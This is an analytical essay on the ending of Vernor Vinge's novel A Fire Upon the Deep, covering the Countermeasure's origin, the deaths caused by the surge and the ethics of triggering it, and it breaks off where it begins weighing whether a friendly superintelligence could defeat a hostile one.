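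Old One's words give only weak support to the idea that it learns the rule on the beach, since it is still thinking about what would have saved it. The timing does fit, because something stronger is now treating Old One as prey.

Nothing in the novel enforces the rule. Vrinimi's only sanction is to limit its service, and on the last night Old One seizes the transceivers anyway. Old One says Powers normally gain so much from cooperating with each other, which gives them a reason to treat each other well, but they have no such reason with people. A bad reputation in the Beyond can't do them much harm, since most go silent within ten years. No one above them seems to be keeping watch either. The Countermeasure's makers don't reward Old One for its good deeds or punish it for its bad ones, and the surge hits kind and cruel civilizations alike.

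Old One missed one possible payoff. Powers can't work at the Bottom, so it needed small minds to go there for it. Sending them weeks earlier might have saved it, though it thought this probably wouldn't have been enough. But a Power that helped Ravna for this reason would be acting out of prudence, and Good's rule seems to ask for more than that. Vinge appears to see this, since he writes that if people could follow the rule, that might bear on "the plausibility of such kindness in this universe".

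Even in Vinge's most optimistic scenario, the goal for people who remain unaltered is only "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being the masters. That could mean no more than good effects without malice. He also asks of a mind that has grown great enough and looks back, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that ..." This weakens Grondr's reassurance that Vrinimi knows whom Old One grew out of. If a Power may feel little for its own earlier self, knowing its ancestry is of little help in predicting how it will treat strangers.

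Vinge suggests that the new era will be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", which he thinks assumes isolated, unchanging minds connected only by narrow channels. He sees hints of a replacement in Good's rule, and perhaps in rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. By that standard, Pham might count as part of Old One whenever it held enough transceivers, and using him would be no worse than using a hand. The novel is hard to read this way, because Pham has a past that Old One didn't make, and the last thing he wants to tell Ravna is that he is real.

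### The Countermeasure and its makers

It makes little sense to call the Countermeasure benevolent, because goodwill and malice both require a mind. In chapter 41 it finishes its task "without ever a conscious thought". When Ravna first sees it, she reasons that nothing in it can be sentient and that it will do whatever its builder wanted. A little later she thinks of it as "a savior" that is going to kill a million civilizations. It saves people and opposes the Blight without intending to do either.

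The Countermeasure's makers could be benevolent, but the characters know almost nothing about them. Pham says that there are Things that "don't like the Blight", which shows only that they share an enemy with Ravna. He wonders whether the device is signalling to them or provoking a much greater reaction, as an insect bite does. In the second case, whatever sends the surge may be responding to an irritation, with no concern for the people it saves. Leaving a defence where a later age might find it could show concern for the people who would need it, or just thoroughness.

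## The Countermeasure's origin and working

Nobody in the novel meets the Countermeasure's makers, but the prologue shows how two minds unknown to the High Lab's staff helped get the device out of the archive.

### The escape from the High Lab

A few weeks before the Blight's birth, the archaeologists started what Vinge calls "ego-level programs" on their new network. These produced copies of two staff members, Sjana and Arne Olsndot. By the time of the prologue, the copies have grown strange and only occasionally feel almost human. They communicate with barely more bandwidth than two people talking, which keeps them distinct from each other and from the much greater mind forming around them. They call that mind the overness, and they hide when its attention passes near.

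The copies don't understand why they still exist. The evil in the network is only three days old but already beyond anything a human could imagine, so it should have found them long ago. The more hopeful of the two concludes that the humans must have dug up something else too. Its companion suggests a second evil, but the hopeful one suggests an antidote. They have also noticed that the overness is missing some things and misinterpreting others.

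The human Sjana and Arne are conspiring too. They stand in an airless tunnel, unused for five billion years, with their helmets touching so that they can talk without a radio. The copies assume that the dust on the floor is reporting every word, but they decide to help anyway and devise a plan that depends on a deception. Vinge doesn't describe the plan, but later events make it fairly clear.

The Blight knows that the humans are packing their children into coldsleep boxes, and finds it amusing. In its last moments before spreading to other stars, it makes a routine check of the humans' oldest network and finds an inventory record showing that somebody loaded a quantum data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. The Blight drops its schedule and turns its whole attention to that ship. It can reach the frigate only by communications laser, and the crew have switched off nearly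 every sensor that might receive a signal. They can't switch off the one that reports faults in the stardrive, so the Blight gets in through it. It is too late to cancel the jump, and the frigate explodes. The container ship, two hundred thousand kilometres away, jumps safely.

The inventory record was probably bait, because the Countermeasure turns up on the container ship. Vinge's notes support this. In January 1991 he decided that the Blight must not yet know the device had escaped, or it would be better prepared in the Low Beyond. In June he wrote that the Blight had apparently realized later, offstage, "that it had been gulled". The frigate could still have carried a second copy, and it is unclear from the prologue whether the frigate's crew knew they were a decoy.

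After the explosion, the Blight examines itself and finds blind spots that something other than the humans had installed from the beginning. It concludes that two things were born at the High Lab, itself and the poison that had once destroyed it. This makes the hopeful copy look right about the antidote. It also suggests an answer to the copies' puzzle, though Vinge never spells it out: the antidote had got into the recipes from which the Blight was built, and the copies survived in the gaps it had left in the Blight's perception.

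It is less clear how much the refugees understood. The Blight believes that the frigate's crew somehow know they are "rescuing more than themselves". In chapter 41, while joined to the device, Pham tells Ravna what "the ghosts in Countermeasure" expected the surge to do, and names them as Arne and Sjana. Ravna is startled, because the human Arne and Sjana died soon after landing. The ghosts are presumably the two copies, which must have left with the device and understood roughly how it worked. Their human originals may have known much less. In a note to himself, Vinge wrote that the line gives the Olsndots more insight than they had shown before and that he should connect it better with the prologue.

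### Why it lay beside the Blight

In another note at chapter 41, Vinge asks himself whether he has explained why the Countermeasure was stored in the lost archive, and answers that he thinks Sandor, the intelligence company, covers this in chapter 32. He probably means *The Blight’s goal at the Bottom*, a message Sandor posts to the Known Net eight days after Sjandra Kei is destroyed.

Sandor notes that the Blight has been searching for something almost since its birth. Its agents have tried to break into nearly every node at the Top of the Beyond, and its fleets have been looking for archives that are not on the Net. Sandor estimates that the search ends about two thousand seconds before the *Out of Band II* escapes from Harmonious Repose, a stop on its voyage. Less than six hours later, the Blight begins to assemble the fleet that chases the ship. Sandor concludes that the Blight had only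 just learned of the ship, and that the ship either carries what the Blight wants or is on its way to it.

The rest is Sandor's speculation about an earlier Blight and its defeat. If a Blight can hold the High Beyond forever, it is odd that none has done so already, and Sandor's explanation is that the Blight has a natural enemy. The history it proposes follows a familiar pattern in network security. Whoever defeated the earlier Blight destroyed every known copy of its recipe, but because nobody can be sure of finding every copy on a wide network, they also sent out the defence in enormous numbers. A copy of the defence that reached an archive where the Blight was dormant would have nothing to fight and would stay there. The Straumers started both the Blight and the defence five billion years later.

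Sandor's account fits the prologue well except in one detail. Sandor guesses that the Straumers started the defence program "perhaps a little later" than the Blight, but the Blight finds that its blind spots have been there from the beginning. Sandor also writes as if the weakened defence chose on its own to retreat to the Bottom, where no Power would think of looking. The prologue suggests that the copies and the Olsndots did at least some of the planning, though it doesn't show who picked the destination.

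Vinge seems to have meant the theory to be largely true. In April 1991 he noted that the Net should have most of the facts about the Countermeasure right, "except for its connection with Zone storm". The finished novel fits this note, since Sandor never suspects that the device is behind the recent disturbances in the Zones.

Sandor also proposes a test. If the Blight destroys the ship's destination immediately, something there was able to hurt it. If it doesn't, it may have been looking for something that would make it stronger. The fleet never arrives, so nobody can run the test, but in chapter 41 Pham says that the Blight now wants to destroy the planet and its solar system.

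### Possible makers

When Ravna first sees the Countermeasure, she wonders whether the Blight or an enemy of the Blight built it. By the end of the book an enemy seems much more likely, because the device's only known use is to kill the Blight. There is some reason to suspect the Blight, though. At its birth, it thinks the missing item might be something it had learned in its fall, which would have made it more powerful, though it considers poison more likely. The two also look alike. The Blight's machinery at the High Lab spreads as mold curling out of the walls, and the Countermeasure spends most of the novel as scum on the walls of the refugee ship. Vinge probably didn't intend this resemblance as a clue, since he cut a line comparing the Blight to a fungus because it clashed with his description of the Countermeasure.

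The Countermeasure's maker must have been an enemy of the Blight in some sense, but almost anyone could have been. Pham suspects that such an enemy may still be active. In chapter 33 he says that the way the two Skroderiders brought their news to Relay "smells of setup", perhaps by something opposing the Blight that used them without their knowledge. He offers no further evidence.

Pham makes the most definite statement about the device's origin when he says that something beyond the Powers designed it. He is joined to it at the time and working out what it is, so he is better placed to know than anyone else. He is much less sure who will respond to it, and wonders aloud whether there are "Cloud People" and the device is signalling to them. The Cloud People could also be its makers, but Pham doesn't say so.

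Pham also says that the Riders' Myth is real, which Ravna takes to mean that there are Powers beyond the Powers. He says the Skroderiders ought to know, because "they learned the last time", which implies that their race existed during the Blight's previous defeat. This fits his suspicion that the Blight helped design them. If he is right on both points, a race that the Blight partly made has preserved the memory of the Blight's defeat. The myth does little to identify the Countermeasure's maker, though, because a moment later Pham uses the same name for the device itself. One of Vinge's readers asked him to clarify these references.

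Vinge's notes include another possibility, the "notion that the Zones must be sentient". If so, the device might be prodding the Zones themselves. The published chapter doesn't explore this idea.

Sandor and Pham may both be right. Something beyond the Powers could have designed the device, and lesser beings who survived the earlier war could have copied it into every archive they could reach. This is an interpretation, but it explains more of the evidence than the idea that a single maker did both.

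### A machine that cannot think

Ravna recognizes the Countermeasure as a kind of machine she has read about, made in the Transcend for use at the Bottom. The idea goes back to chapter 8, where she compares the galaxy to an ocean. *two vernor vinge book reviews*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, in which she describes flotsam constantly drifting down from the top. Some of it can only be made in nearly sentient factories but still works in the depths. A machine like this contains no mind that it could lose by sinking.

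The Countermeasure can run at the Bottom, but it seems to run badly there. In a note at chapter 33, Vinge wrote that it probably couldn't do anything so far down "without something like godshatter". Sandor also regards the retreat to the depths as a discouraging sign. The Bottom was a good hiding place because the Blight was searching far above it, but the device needed outside help there.

The device's uncoordinated attempts to act alone cause the Zone storms during the voyage. According to chapter 33, an ordinary storm moves the boundary in or out by a light-year or so in a decade. About once in a hundred thousand years, somewhere in the galaxy, a surge travels faster than light, and the largest of these on record were thirty light-years high. In the worst storm of the voyage, the Slow Zone engulfs the *Out of Band II* two hundred light-years above the boundary, so this surge is nearly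 seven times as high as the largest on record.

Blueshell and Pham work out the surge's direction from when they lost contact with two ships from Sjandra Kei, which were close together and far from the *Out of Band II*. The link to the first, the fleet's command vessel, failed 150 seconds before the surge hit the *Out of Band II*, but the surge seems to have reached the second ship and their own at about the same time. Pham concludes that it came from the side, and Ravna pictures a huge cliff. Blueshell therefore expects it to pass within hours, but the ship is still in the Slowness after a hundred hours.

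Nobody aboard guesses the cause, and Vinge hoped that most readers wouldn't either. In his notes he calls the device "spastic" without Pham to direct it. He also writes that if the device's purpose is to call for help, it is slightly inconsistent that it can move the boundary two hundred light-years by itself. He decided that it could apparently affect things somewhat on its own.

### What the godshatter adds

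The godshatter supplies the missing coordination, and chapter 33 suggests how it can do so at the Bottom, where the ship's best computers are failing. A few hours of Pham's trances may yield an instant of thought at the level of a Power. Human brains work about as well at the Bottom as they do higher up, so a brain may be the best available place to run Old One's programs. This interpretation would explain why the device needs a living person.

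Old One was probably not essential, since Vinge reminds himself in the same group of notes to make clear that the Countermeasure was not waiting for Old One in particular. Other people in the novel have heard of godshatter. The Dirokimes, an old race from Sjandra Kei, remember one of their own who came back from the Transcend more than a hundred thousand years earlier. His mind was crippled, but he knew and did things that changed their civilization. The device's makers, or the copies who travelled with it, could therefore have known that such people sometimes exist, although counting on one to turn up would have been a big gamble.

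### From the reverse surge to the surge

Once Pham is in control, the device draws power from the sun. Scrupilo, the pack in charge of Woodcarver's cannon, is outside on the hillside and realizes that he has been looking straight at the sun for five seconds without pain. Soon the air is as cold as night and the stars are the brightest light in the sky. Pham says that the dimming is temporary and that something has to power the manoeuvre. Vinge wanted readers to notice both how enormous this power is and "how small it is beside the unseen", so the sun seems to power only the first step. Nobody explains where the energy for the surge comes from.

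The Countermeasure begins with a reverse surge. The Bottom of the Beyond draws back, like the sea before a tsunami, and leaves the Tines' world in conditions like those of the High Beyond or even the lowest part of the Transcend. Vinge and his friends considered "undertow" and "riptide" as words for the retreating water. In one draft, the change also showed in the Tines, whose packs briefly merged into strange superpacks. Vinge cut this in June 1991 because that version didn't mention superpacks anywhere else. A reader had also pointed out that superpacks would need technical help to form.

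The reverse surge lets the device do things that are impossible at the Bottom. Pham says they have "bootstrapped to a decent Zone", where things can really happen. The device uses its limited abilities to raise the limit on what is possible around it, then does the difficult part under those better conditions.

Pham reports that something very far away has heard him and is coming. In his notes, Vinge reminds himself to make it very explicit that Pham is using the Countermeasure to call for help. Pham himself isn't certain whether the signal is a message or only an irritant. Either way, the response is far out of proportion to it.

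Then the surge arrives, and the Slow Zone rushes outward past the planet and the fleet. Pham guesses it will rise a thousand or ten thousand light-years, far enough to kill enormous numbers of people who have nothing to do with the Blight.

### The race with the fleet

Ravna reads the fleet's progress from her dataset. When the reverse surge begins, the fleet is forty-five hours away. Its speed then jumps to twenty light-years an hour, which cuts the wait to barely two hours, so it must be about forty light-years away and had been covering a little less than one light-year an hour. Seconds later it is travelling at thirty light-years an hour. At Ravna's last reading, it is thirty light-years away and will arrive in five minutes, which works out to 360 light-years an hour.

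| Stage | Speed | Distance left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reverse surge | About 0.9 light-years an hour (arithmetic) | About 40 light-years (arithmetic) | 45 hours |
| As it begins | 20 light-years an hour | About 40 light-years (arithmetic) | Barely two hours |
| Ravna's last reading | 360 light-years an hour (arithmetic) | 30 light-years | Five minutes |
| After the surge, without a ramscoop | 0.03 of light speed | 30 light-years | 1,000 years |
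| After the surge, with a ramscoop | 0.3 of light speed | 30 light-years | 100 years (arithmetic) |

The 0.03 figure comes from one of Vinge's notes, where he converts it to 9,000 kilometres a second. Neither slower-than-light figure allows for speeding up or slowing down. The ramscoop speed is roughly that of the Qeng Ho's ships, and the Blight's fleet lost its ramscoops in the earlier battle.

The numbers are not exact. Ravna and Pham go on talking after the five-minute warning, and Pham still puts the fleet thirty light-years out, although it should have come six light-years closer every minute. But the numbers do show the danger of the reverse surge. The device can't call for the surge without first improving conditions over a wide region, and the fleet is inside it. When Ravna sees the fleet speeding up, she asks Pham why he is helping the Blight. If the call had gone unanswered for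 another five minutes, the Countermeasure would have helped the Blight win.

### Why it works

The Blight recognizes what is happening. Pham says that it has feared this all along and that this is what killed it before. Its fleet races forward, but it is too late. Knowing about the weapon doesn't help, because the surge takes away what any superintelligence needs to run. Once the Slow Zone covers a region, the Blight cannot think there or leave faster than light.

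The Countermeasure only has to produce its effect before the Blight can reach it, however intelligent the Blight is. It doesn't have to predict the Blight's next move or find a flaw in its reasoning, which a machine without a mind could hardly do.

However, getting the Countermeasure to that point required outwitting the Blight. Something hid blind spots in the Blight's design, the fugitives fooled it about which ship mattered, and the device went where the Blight wasn't looking. This was possible at the High Lab only because the Blight was newborn and its enemies had tampered with it before its birth.

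### What happened before

The surge may imprison the Blight without destroying every trace of it. Arne and Sjana's ghosts thought it might reach the Transcend and "encyst" the Blight in place, and Pham supposes that this happened the last time. The earlier Blight was destroyed as a living mind, but its recipe survived in the archive.

Chapter 33 probably refers to that earlier surge. While the *Out of Band II* is trapped, Pham asks Ravna what the Ur-Partition, an event about five billion years in the past, really was. He says some people think it was a surge so big that it swallowed the races who might have recorded it. In chapter 41 he describes the coming surge in almost the same terms, as the one nobody believes in because nobody is left to record it. The dates also match, since the prologue places both the Blight's former dominion and the loss of the archive about five billion years ago.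 Vinge worried in a note that the earlier conversation was "a little too apt".

Lorrey (1997), in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, quotes Hal Finney's independent estimate of the date. Finney starts from a statement that the Zones are shrinking at 710 metres a second, or about 2,000 light-years every billion years. He reckons that if the last surge pushed the Slow Zone out beyond the edge of the Transcend, the boundary has retreated some 10,000 light-years since then, which would take five billion years. He thinks this is far too long for the galaxy's known history, and suggests that the boundary might have retreated faster at first, so that the earlier Blight could have lived only a billion or two years ago. His original answer agrees with the prologue, but this may be partly luck, since the 10,000 light-years is a rough guess and the unrounded speed gives a little over four billion years.

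If the boundary does creep back in this way, it could explain why the Straumers found the archive where they did. The prologue says that "in this era" the dead planet's star lies just inside the Transcend. That phrase might refer only to the star's motion around the galaxy. But the planet could also have spent aeons in the Slow Zone after the last surge, and then in the Beyond. The Blight's recipe could not run in either zone, so it would have become dangerous again only when the Transcend reached the planet.

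## What the surge cost and whether it was justified

In chapter 41, when the surge is already on its way, Ravna asks Pham how high it will sweep. "A thousand light-years? Ten thousand? I'm not sure," he says, so he has set off a disaster without knowing its size to within a factor of ten.

### Counting the dead

Nobody in the novel counts the dead. The two relevant figures come from Ravna's thoughts in the minutes before the surge. She thinks of the "trillions who lived in peace" on the worlds above her, and a little later that the Countermeasure is going to kill "a million civilizations". The trillions are everyone she pities, so that figure is not a death toll. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. A million civilizations with a billion people each, a modest population for a culture with starships, would hold a thousand trillion people. Ravna knows the Beyond well from her work at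 Relay, but she is in shock and thinking in round numbers.

The summaries also disagree. SuperSummary says that millions of advanced civilizations fall into the Slow Zone, while the reviewer at Kara.Reviews says that Ravna and Pham indirectly kill billions of people. EBSCO says only that "a substantial piece of high civilization" suffers a setback, which is much too mild. A figure in the thousands is also too low. The Apple Books description mentions thousands of worlds, but those are the worlds the Blight destroys.

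Finney (1997), in *A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, estimated the width of the affected region from the return addresses on Net messages. The last message in the book comes from the Society for Rational Investigation, which is getting no answer from sites to spinward (the direction in which the galaxy turns), so Finney places the Society right at the edge of the surge. His copy of the novel puts the Society 5,700 light-years antispinward of Sjandra Kei in one chapter and 7,500 in another. Sjandra Kei is about 1,500 light-years spinward of the Tines' world, so the Society is some 4,000 to 6,000 light-years from the Countermeasure. If the surge spread equally in both directions, the region is about 10,000 light-years wide.

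### What the Slow Zone takes away

The quickest deaths would come wherever people relied on advanced machines to stay alive. During the fall of Relay, even Ravna's pressure suit began to fail within minutes. Vinge remarks that the Docks were vulnerable because Vrinimi had built them on agrav instead of putting them in an ordinary orbit, so a more cautiously built habitat might survive the same shock. Most ships between the stars would have no ramscoop or coldsleep boxes, so their crews would be as stuck as the Blight's fleet, with no way to sleep through the voyage home.

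The surge would stop minds that need the upper Zones. The Blight was the target, but the surge would also stop any innocent Power in the part of the Transcend it reached, as well as the human-level machines of the Beyond. Stopping may not always mean death. A machine whose state somebody had saved might run again if the Slow Zone ever drew back past it, as the Blight's recipe did. But a mind is dead for practical purposes if nobody is left who could restart it.

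Worlds whose people survive would lose starships and the Net, and with them most of what they could not make for themselves. Ravna, for example, has a crippled ship with a good library, 151 children still in coldsleep, and neighbours who have only just acquired cannon. Survivors elsewhere might be better off, or much worse off if their planet could not feed them all. They would also lose the chance to rise. Ravna mourns people who "made their own way toward the heights", and Vinge worried in a note of April 1991 that this made her too sympathetic to those trying to become Powers.

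Damien Sullivan, replying to Finney, compared the victims to ants when men fight near an anthill. He wrote that more ants die from the disruption of the hill than from being stepped on. On this view, the collapse of trade and support would kill more people than the first failures of machinery. That is plausible, though Vinge never sets a scene on any of the submerged worlds.

Sullivan made a more hopeful point in a later post, while trying to explain why anyone would design the Zones. He argued that new intelligent species evolve in the Slow Zone and then climb out of it, whereas the Beyond is too overrun for any to appear there. A larger Slow Zone should then produce more of them. This may well be true in the story, but evolution takes many millions of years, and new species would not help the people who were living on those worlds when the surge hit.

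### The aftermath

Once the light comes back, Ravna's dataset can't detect any ultradrives. According to Finney, her instruments put the Tines' world between 1,000 and 30,000 light-years inside the Slow Zone. According to SuperSummary, she accepts in the epilogue that she will never know whether the surge reached the Blight, and she chooses to believe that it did.

Readers have slightly more evidence, because the Society for Rational Investigation gets no answer from the Transcend above the affected region either. Finney takes this as confirmation that the surge engulfed the Powers there, but the silence is weak evidence because a living Blight would cause it too. Weeks earlier, Sandor had reported that the Blight's attacks had already left the high network "in shambles". Finney's better argument is that the Blight had not spread very far on the galactic scale. He infers this from the languages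 in which its victims' messages travelled, since a message that reaches the ship through few translations probably started nearby. He admits that he is speculating.

It is also unclear how long the change will last. Vinge writes that the region is as deep in the Slowness as Old Earth "and as permanent", while in EBSCO's summary the setback lasts "for some period of time". Both could be right. At the 710 metres a second that Finney cites for the normal shrinking of the Zones, a retreat of even a thousand light-years would take over 400 million years, which is effectively permanent for any civilization.

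*The Children of the Sky*, Vinge's 2011 sequel, makes the boundary look less dependable. In the decade after the surge, Ravna pushes the Tines towards advanced technology because she expects the stranded fleet to build ramscoops and resume its journey. Then a Zone shift puts the Tines' world back in the Beyond for a few minutes, and the fleet's distance falls from thirty light-years to an estimated twenty. At the three percent of light speed that Vinge assumed in his notes, ten light-years is more than three centuries of travel, so the Tines lose a third of their margin. The ship's sensors record the shift while one of Ravna's opponents is in charge of the ship, and at the end of the book Ravna still believes the fleet is thirty light-years away. The story stops on a cliffhanger, as TV Tropes notes, without revealing whether the fleet arrives.

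Vinge seems to have had something like this in mind before the first novel came out. In July 1991 he noted that if the godshatter thought it important to kill the ships that had ramscoops, something could probably still be done at the Tines' world, even after the surge, to help the Blight. He tagged the note as important for a sequel. Elsewhere he reminded himself to leave the planet and the space around it with "the widest possible set of options" for later books.

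### The case for the surge

The surge was justified only if the Blight would otherwise have kept destroying or enslaving civilizations, and only if the surge could stop it and nothing less could. The surge must also have destroyed less than the Blight would have, and the people who set it off must have had the right to decide for everyone else.

During the lull in chapter 16, the Blight seems unlikely to expand further, and Old One shares the general view that it has natural limits. People expect death to keep spreading through the Blighted region for about ten years, after which settlers will cautiously return. Anyone who believed this would have had no justification for submerging thousands of light-years of inhabited space. The attack on Relay that same evening proves the optimists wrong. Some months later, Sandor reports that the Blight is still expanding physically "with no end in sight",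 and according to Finney, the Blight eventually takes over Sandor too.

The Blight was clearly not finished, but it might not have taken everything. Nearly all the evidence concerns the High Beyond and the Transcend, where its machines worked best. Finney imagines the Low Beyond surviving under it as something like Vichy France, which kept a limited independence under German occupation. Sullivan predicts only the loss of the whole High Beyond and the Low Transcend, "and who knows what after that".

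It is hard to think of a lesser measure that would have worked. Neither Old One nor Relay's defences could hold off the Blight, and even after the survivors of Sjandra Kei had sacrificed their ships, the Blight's remaining fleet was less than two days from the Tines' world.

Perhaps the surge could have been smaller. Finney suggests that the godshatter tuned it to do no more damage than necessary. Pham's words count against this, because he says he doesn't know how high it will go and that something else sends it. But Finney has a good point about timing. He thinks the earlier Blight had conquered most of the galaxy before its defeat, which took a surge on nearly the same scale. If that is right, waiting until everyone was sure about the Blight would have made stopping it more destructive.

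Pham is confident that the surge will work. He says the Blight knows he can destroy it "just as it was destroyed before". But the Blight's recipe survived that earlier defeat, so even if the surge worked as he hoped, it brought a very long peace without removing the danger for good.

### A break-even example

To justify the surge by the size of the losses, a defender has to believe that it would lose fewer worlds on average than doing nothing. Let *s* be the share of all worlds that the surge destroys, *L* the share that the galaxy loses if the Blight wins, and *p* the chance that the Blight wins if nobody acts. Suppose for now that the surge always works. Acting then loses *s* for certain, while doing nothing loses *pL* on average. Acting has the lower expected loss only if *pL* is greater than *s*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *s/L*.

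| Share the surge destroys (*s*) | Share lost if the Blight wins (*L*) | Chance of a Blight victory above which acting is better (*s/L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 4% | None: acting is always worse |

These figures are illustrative. The values of *L* are guesses, but the values of *s* have some basis. The Known Net links hundreds of millions of worlds, so a million civilizations with one world each would make up one percent of them or less. Finney's estimate of the width gives a higher share. He takes the Beyond to be about 5,000 light-years deep, and its outer edge is roughly 40,000 light-years from the galactic centre. Its inner edge is then about 220,000 light-years around, and a region 10,000 light-years wide covers a little under five percent of that.

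When the Blight is dangerous enough, as in the first two rows, acting makes sense even if the Blight will probably fail on its own. Someone who shared the general opinion in chapter 16 would choose a row nearer the bottom of the table and would also have thought *p* was small.

If the surge succeeds with probability *q*, and a failed surge leaves the Blight as likely to win as before, acting loses *s* plus (1 − *q*)*pL*. The break-even chance rises to *s/(qL)*. With *s* at 5 percent, *L* at 50 percent and *q* at 80 percent, it goes from 10 to 12.5 percent. Some doubt about whether the surge would reach the Blight therefore weakens the case for it only slightly.

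Isolation has the opposite effect. Suppose the surge covers 5 percent of all worlds but destroys only two-fifths of them and isolates the rest, and that isolation is a fifth as bad as destruction. The effective loss is then 5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 2.6 percent, and with *L* at 50 percent the break-even chance falls to 5.2 percent. Readers might weigh isolation differently, and they would also have to decide how bad it is to be the Blight's puppet, which could easily be worse than death.

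The novel doesn't give real values for any of this. Pham's two guesses about the surge's height differ by a factor of ten, so if the surge spreads sideways as far as it climbs, the areas of the galaxy's disc it would cover differ by a factor of a hundred. Nobody says how many submerged worlds survive or puts a number on the Blight's chances, and the best-informed people in the Beyond were badly wrong about those chances a few hours before Relay fell.

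### Harm as a side effect

An expected-loss calculation counts every world equally, including worlds that the Blight would never have touched. Many people think it also matters how innocent people come to be harmed, and the doctrine of double effect is an attempt to explain why. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its standard form, an act that harms innocent people can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent doesn't intend the harm, the harm is not the means to the good result, and the good result outweighs the harm. The usual example contrasts two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. The other bombs the same people to terrify their government into surrendering. Under the doctrine, the first pilot's act may be permissible, but the second's never is.

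Pham is like the pilot who bombs the factory. His plan would have worked just as well if every world between the Bottom and the Blight had been empty, so it doesn't depend on harming anyone there. Old One's wish for vengeance doesn't change this, because it is aimed at the Blight.

The Blight's own victims are a harder case. It acts through the people it has taken over, so killing them may be part of destroying it. In chapter 16 the general belief is that the people in the Blighted regions are already gone, and if so, the surge did not kill them. But Greenstalk's recovery gives some reason to doubt this. The Blight took her over at Harmonious Repose, and she slowly recovered after Pham destroyed her skrode, the cart through which it had controlled her. She may have recovered only because the Blight had controlled her so briefly, or because she is a Skroderider. If some of the others could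 have recovered too, then the surge killed people who could have been freed, in order to stop the Blight from acting through them.

Pham also probably couldn't have weighed the good against the harm, as the doctrine requires, because he didn't know how large the surge would be. The best reply is that the godshatter may have known more than Pham could put into words, and that the ghosts of Arne and Sjana did expect the surge to be enormous. Even so, nobody in the scene says that the surge is worth the harm. Ravna feels "sudden wild hope" when she realizes that the fleet will be trapped, and thinks of the civilizations above her only afterwards.

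### Deciding for everyone

Nobody in the Beyond agreed to the surge, including Ravna, who had crossed much of the galaxy to make it possible. When she lands on the Tines' world, she knows only that the refugee ship may hold something that can hurt the Blight. She apologizes to Woodcarver for bringing the fleet down on them, not for the surge. When the fleet speeds up, she asks Pham whether he has worked a miracle "of ill". By the time he explains, the surge is coming and she can't stop it.

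*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) discusses situations in which any one member of a group can do something that affects them all. In one example, each of many countries can cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Every country judges the benefits as honestly as it can, but the cooling goes ahead if even one is too optimistic. A mistake becomes more likely as more parties are able to act. If twenty parties each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The paper recommends that people in this position be much less willing to act on their own judgment and give weight to what the rest of the group thinks or would think.

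The Straumers are a better example of this than Pham is. Many civilizations could have carried a dangerous recipe from an archive up to the Transcend. Most were presumably careful or lucky enough, but it took only one overconfident party to wake the Blight. The Alliance for the Defense, the fanatics who destroyed Sjandra Kei, is another example, since its members thought they were acting for everyone's good.

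Pham seems to have been the only person able to use the Countermeasure, so he wasn't the rashest of many who could have. If Sandor is right that copies of the defence went out in enormous numbers, many other people may have come near one in the past five billion years. But they would have needed something like godshatter to control it, and that requirement may have worked as a safeguard whether or not the makers intended one.

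He also knew things that nobody on the Net knew, and asking the Net would have been dangerous because the Blight had been searching its upper levels and would probably have read the question. The Net's opinion would not have been much use anyway, since on the afternoon before Relay fell, most of the Beyond would have voted against the surge for reasons that proved wrong within hours.

This excuses Pham for not asking, but it doesn't show that people would have said yes. If the inhabitants of the Beyond had to choose before knowing where they lived, they would have good reason to accept the surge, provided it lowered each person's overall risk. In fact, they did know. Those in the High Beyond, close to the Blight, had the most to gain from a desperate measure. Those near the Bottom had much less to fear from the Blight, which worked badly at that depth, but the surge engulfed them too because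 they were in its path. They suffered the most for other people's safety and had the strongest claim to be consulted.

### How readers took the ending

Finney disliked the ending because it was so destructive, calling it "burning down the village in order to save it". He quoted a character of Vinge's who says, "In some ways the Revenge was a worse thing than the Blight itself." Lorrey, replying to him, recalled a similar judgment from "The Blabber", a short story with a related setting, in which someone blames the Tines for the Revenge. TV Tropes places that story at least thousands of years after the novel. If the story is canon, later generations remember the surge as a crime. Sullivan doubted that it is, because he thought it was a prototype that doesn't fit the novel very well.

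Sullivan thought the surge's destructiveness was "rather part of the point". He compared the ending to Larry Niven's novel *The Ringworld Engineers*, since in both "a small fraction die to save the whole", but added that the whole is so large that the fraction is beyond imagining. He and Finney largely agree about the facts, since Finney too thought the surge was fairly local and hoped that it had covered everything the Blight held. They differ over whether the ending can feel like a victory when even a small fraction means so many deaths.

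The reviewer at Kara.Reviews concludes that killing so many and stranding whole planets was "probably not" moral but was "probably" necessary. Both judgments can be true if, as Michael Walzer argued in a 1973 essay on the problem of dirty hands, a leader can do the right thing for everyone and still be guilty of a wrong. On this view, Ravna and Pham can owe something to the people they harmed even if the surge was the best choice available, though Ravna is in no position to make amends.

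SuperSummary is more accepting, and treats isolation and physical limits as sacrifices necessary for safety. Other readers object to the storytelling. A reader on Hardcover, a book-tracking site, had put up with a great deal of personal tragedy in the hope that a galaxy-saving battle would make it worthwhile, but found the ending "ambiguous and unsatisfying" and the solution a deus ex machina. A reviewer on Worlds Without End enjoyed it and singled out the imagery of oceans, waves and the ground between the tides. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, a critical entry on his career, remarks on the "usual coldness" of the backgrounds to his earlier novels. The same quality is easy to see in this novel, which gives one sentence to the million civilizations lost in the rescue.

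Vinge expected the complaint about the deus ex machina. In June 1991 he wrote to one of his readers that people might suspect the author, who had already pulled "one Power beyond the Powers rabbit out of the hat", of being about to bring Pham back to life as well. He had also wondered whether the ending was still too unexplained, and thought of telling it from inside Pham's mind to make it clearer. The published chapter does this for about a page. Pham looks up at a dark wall of sea and understands that he has caused a "catastrophe beyond mind", but he never asks himself whether he should have.

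## Setting one superintelligence against another

Pham sets off the surge because nothing gentler is left to try. The gentler way would have been for a friendly Power to beat the Blight while everyone in the Beyond kept out of the way. Some people hope for much the same in real life, and expect good AI to protect them from bad AI. The hope rests on five premises:

1. A friendly superintelligence exists when the hostile one appears.
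2. The friendly one is strong enough to win.
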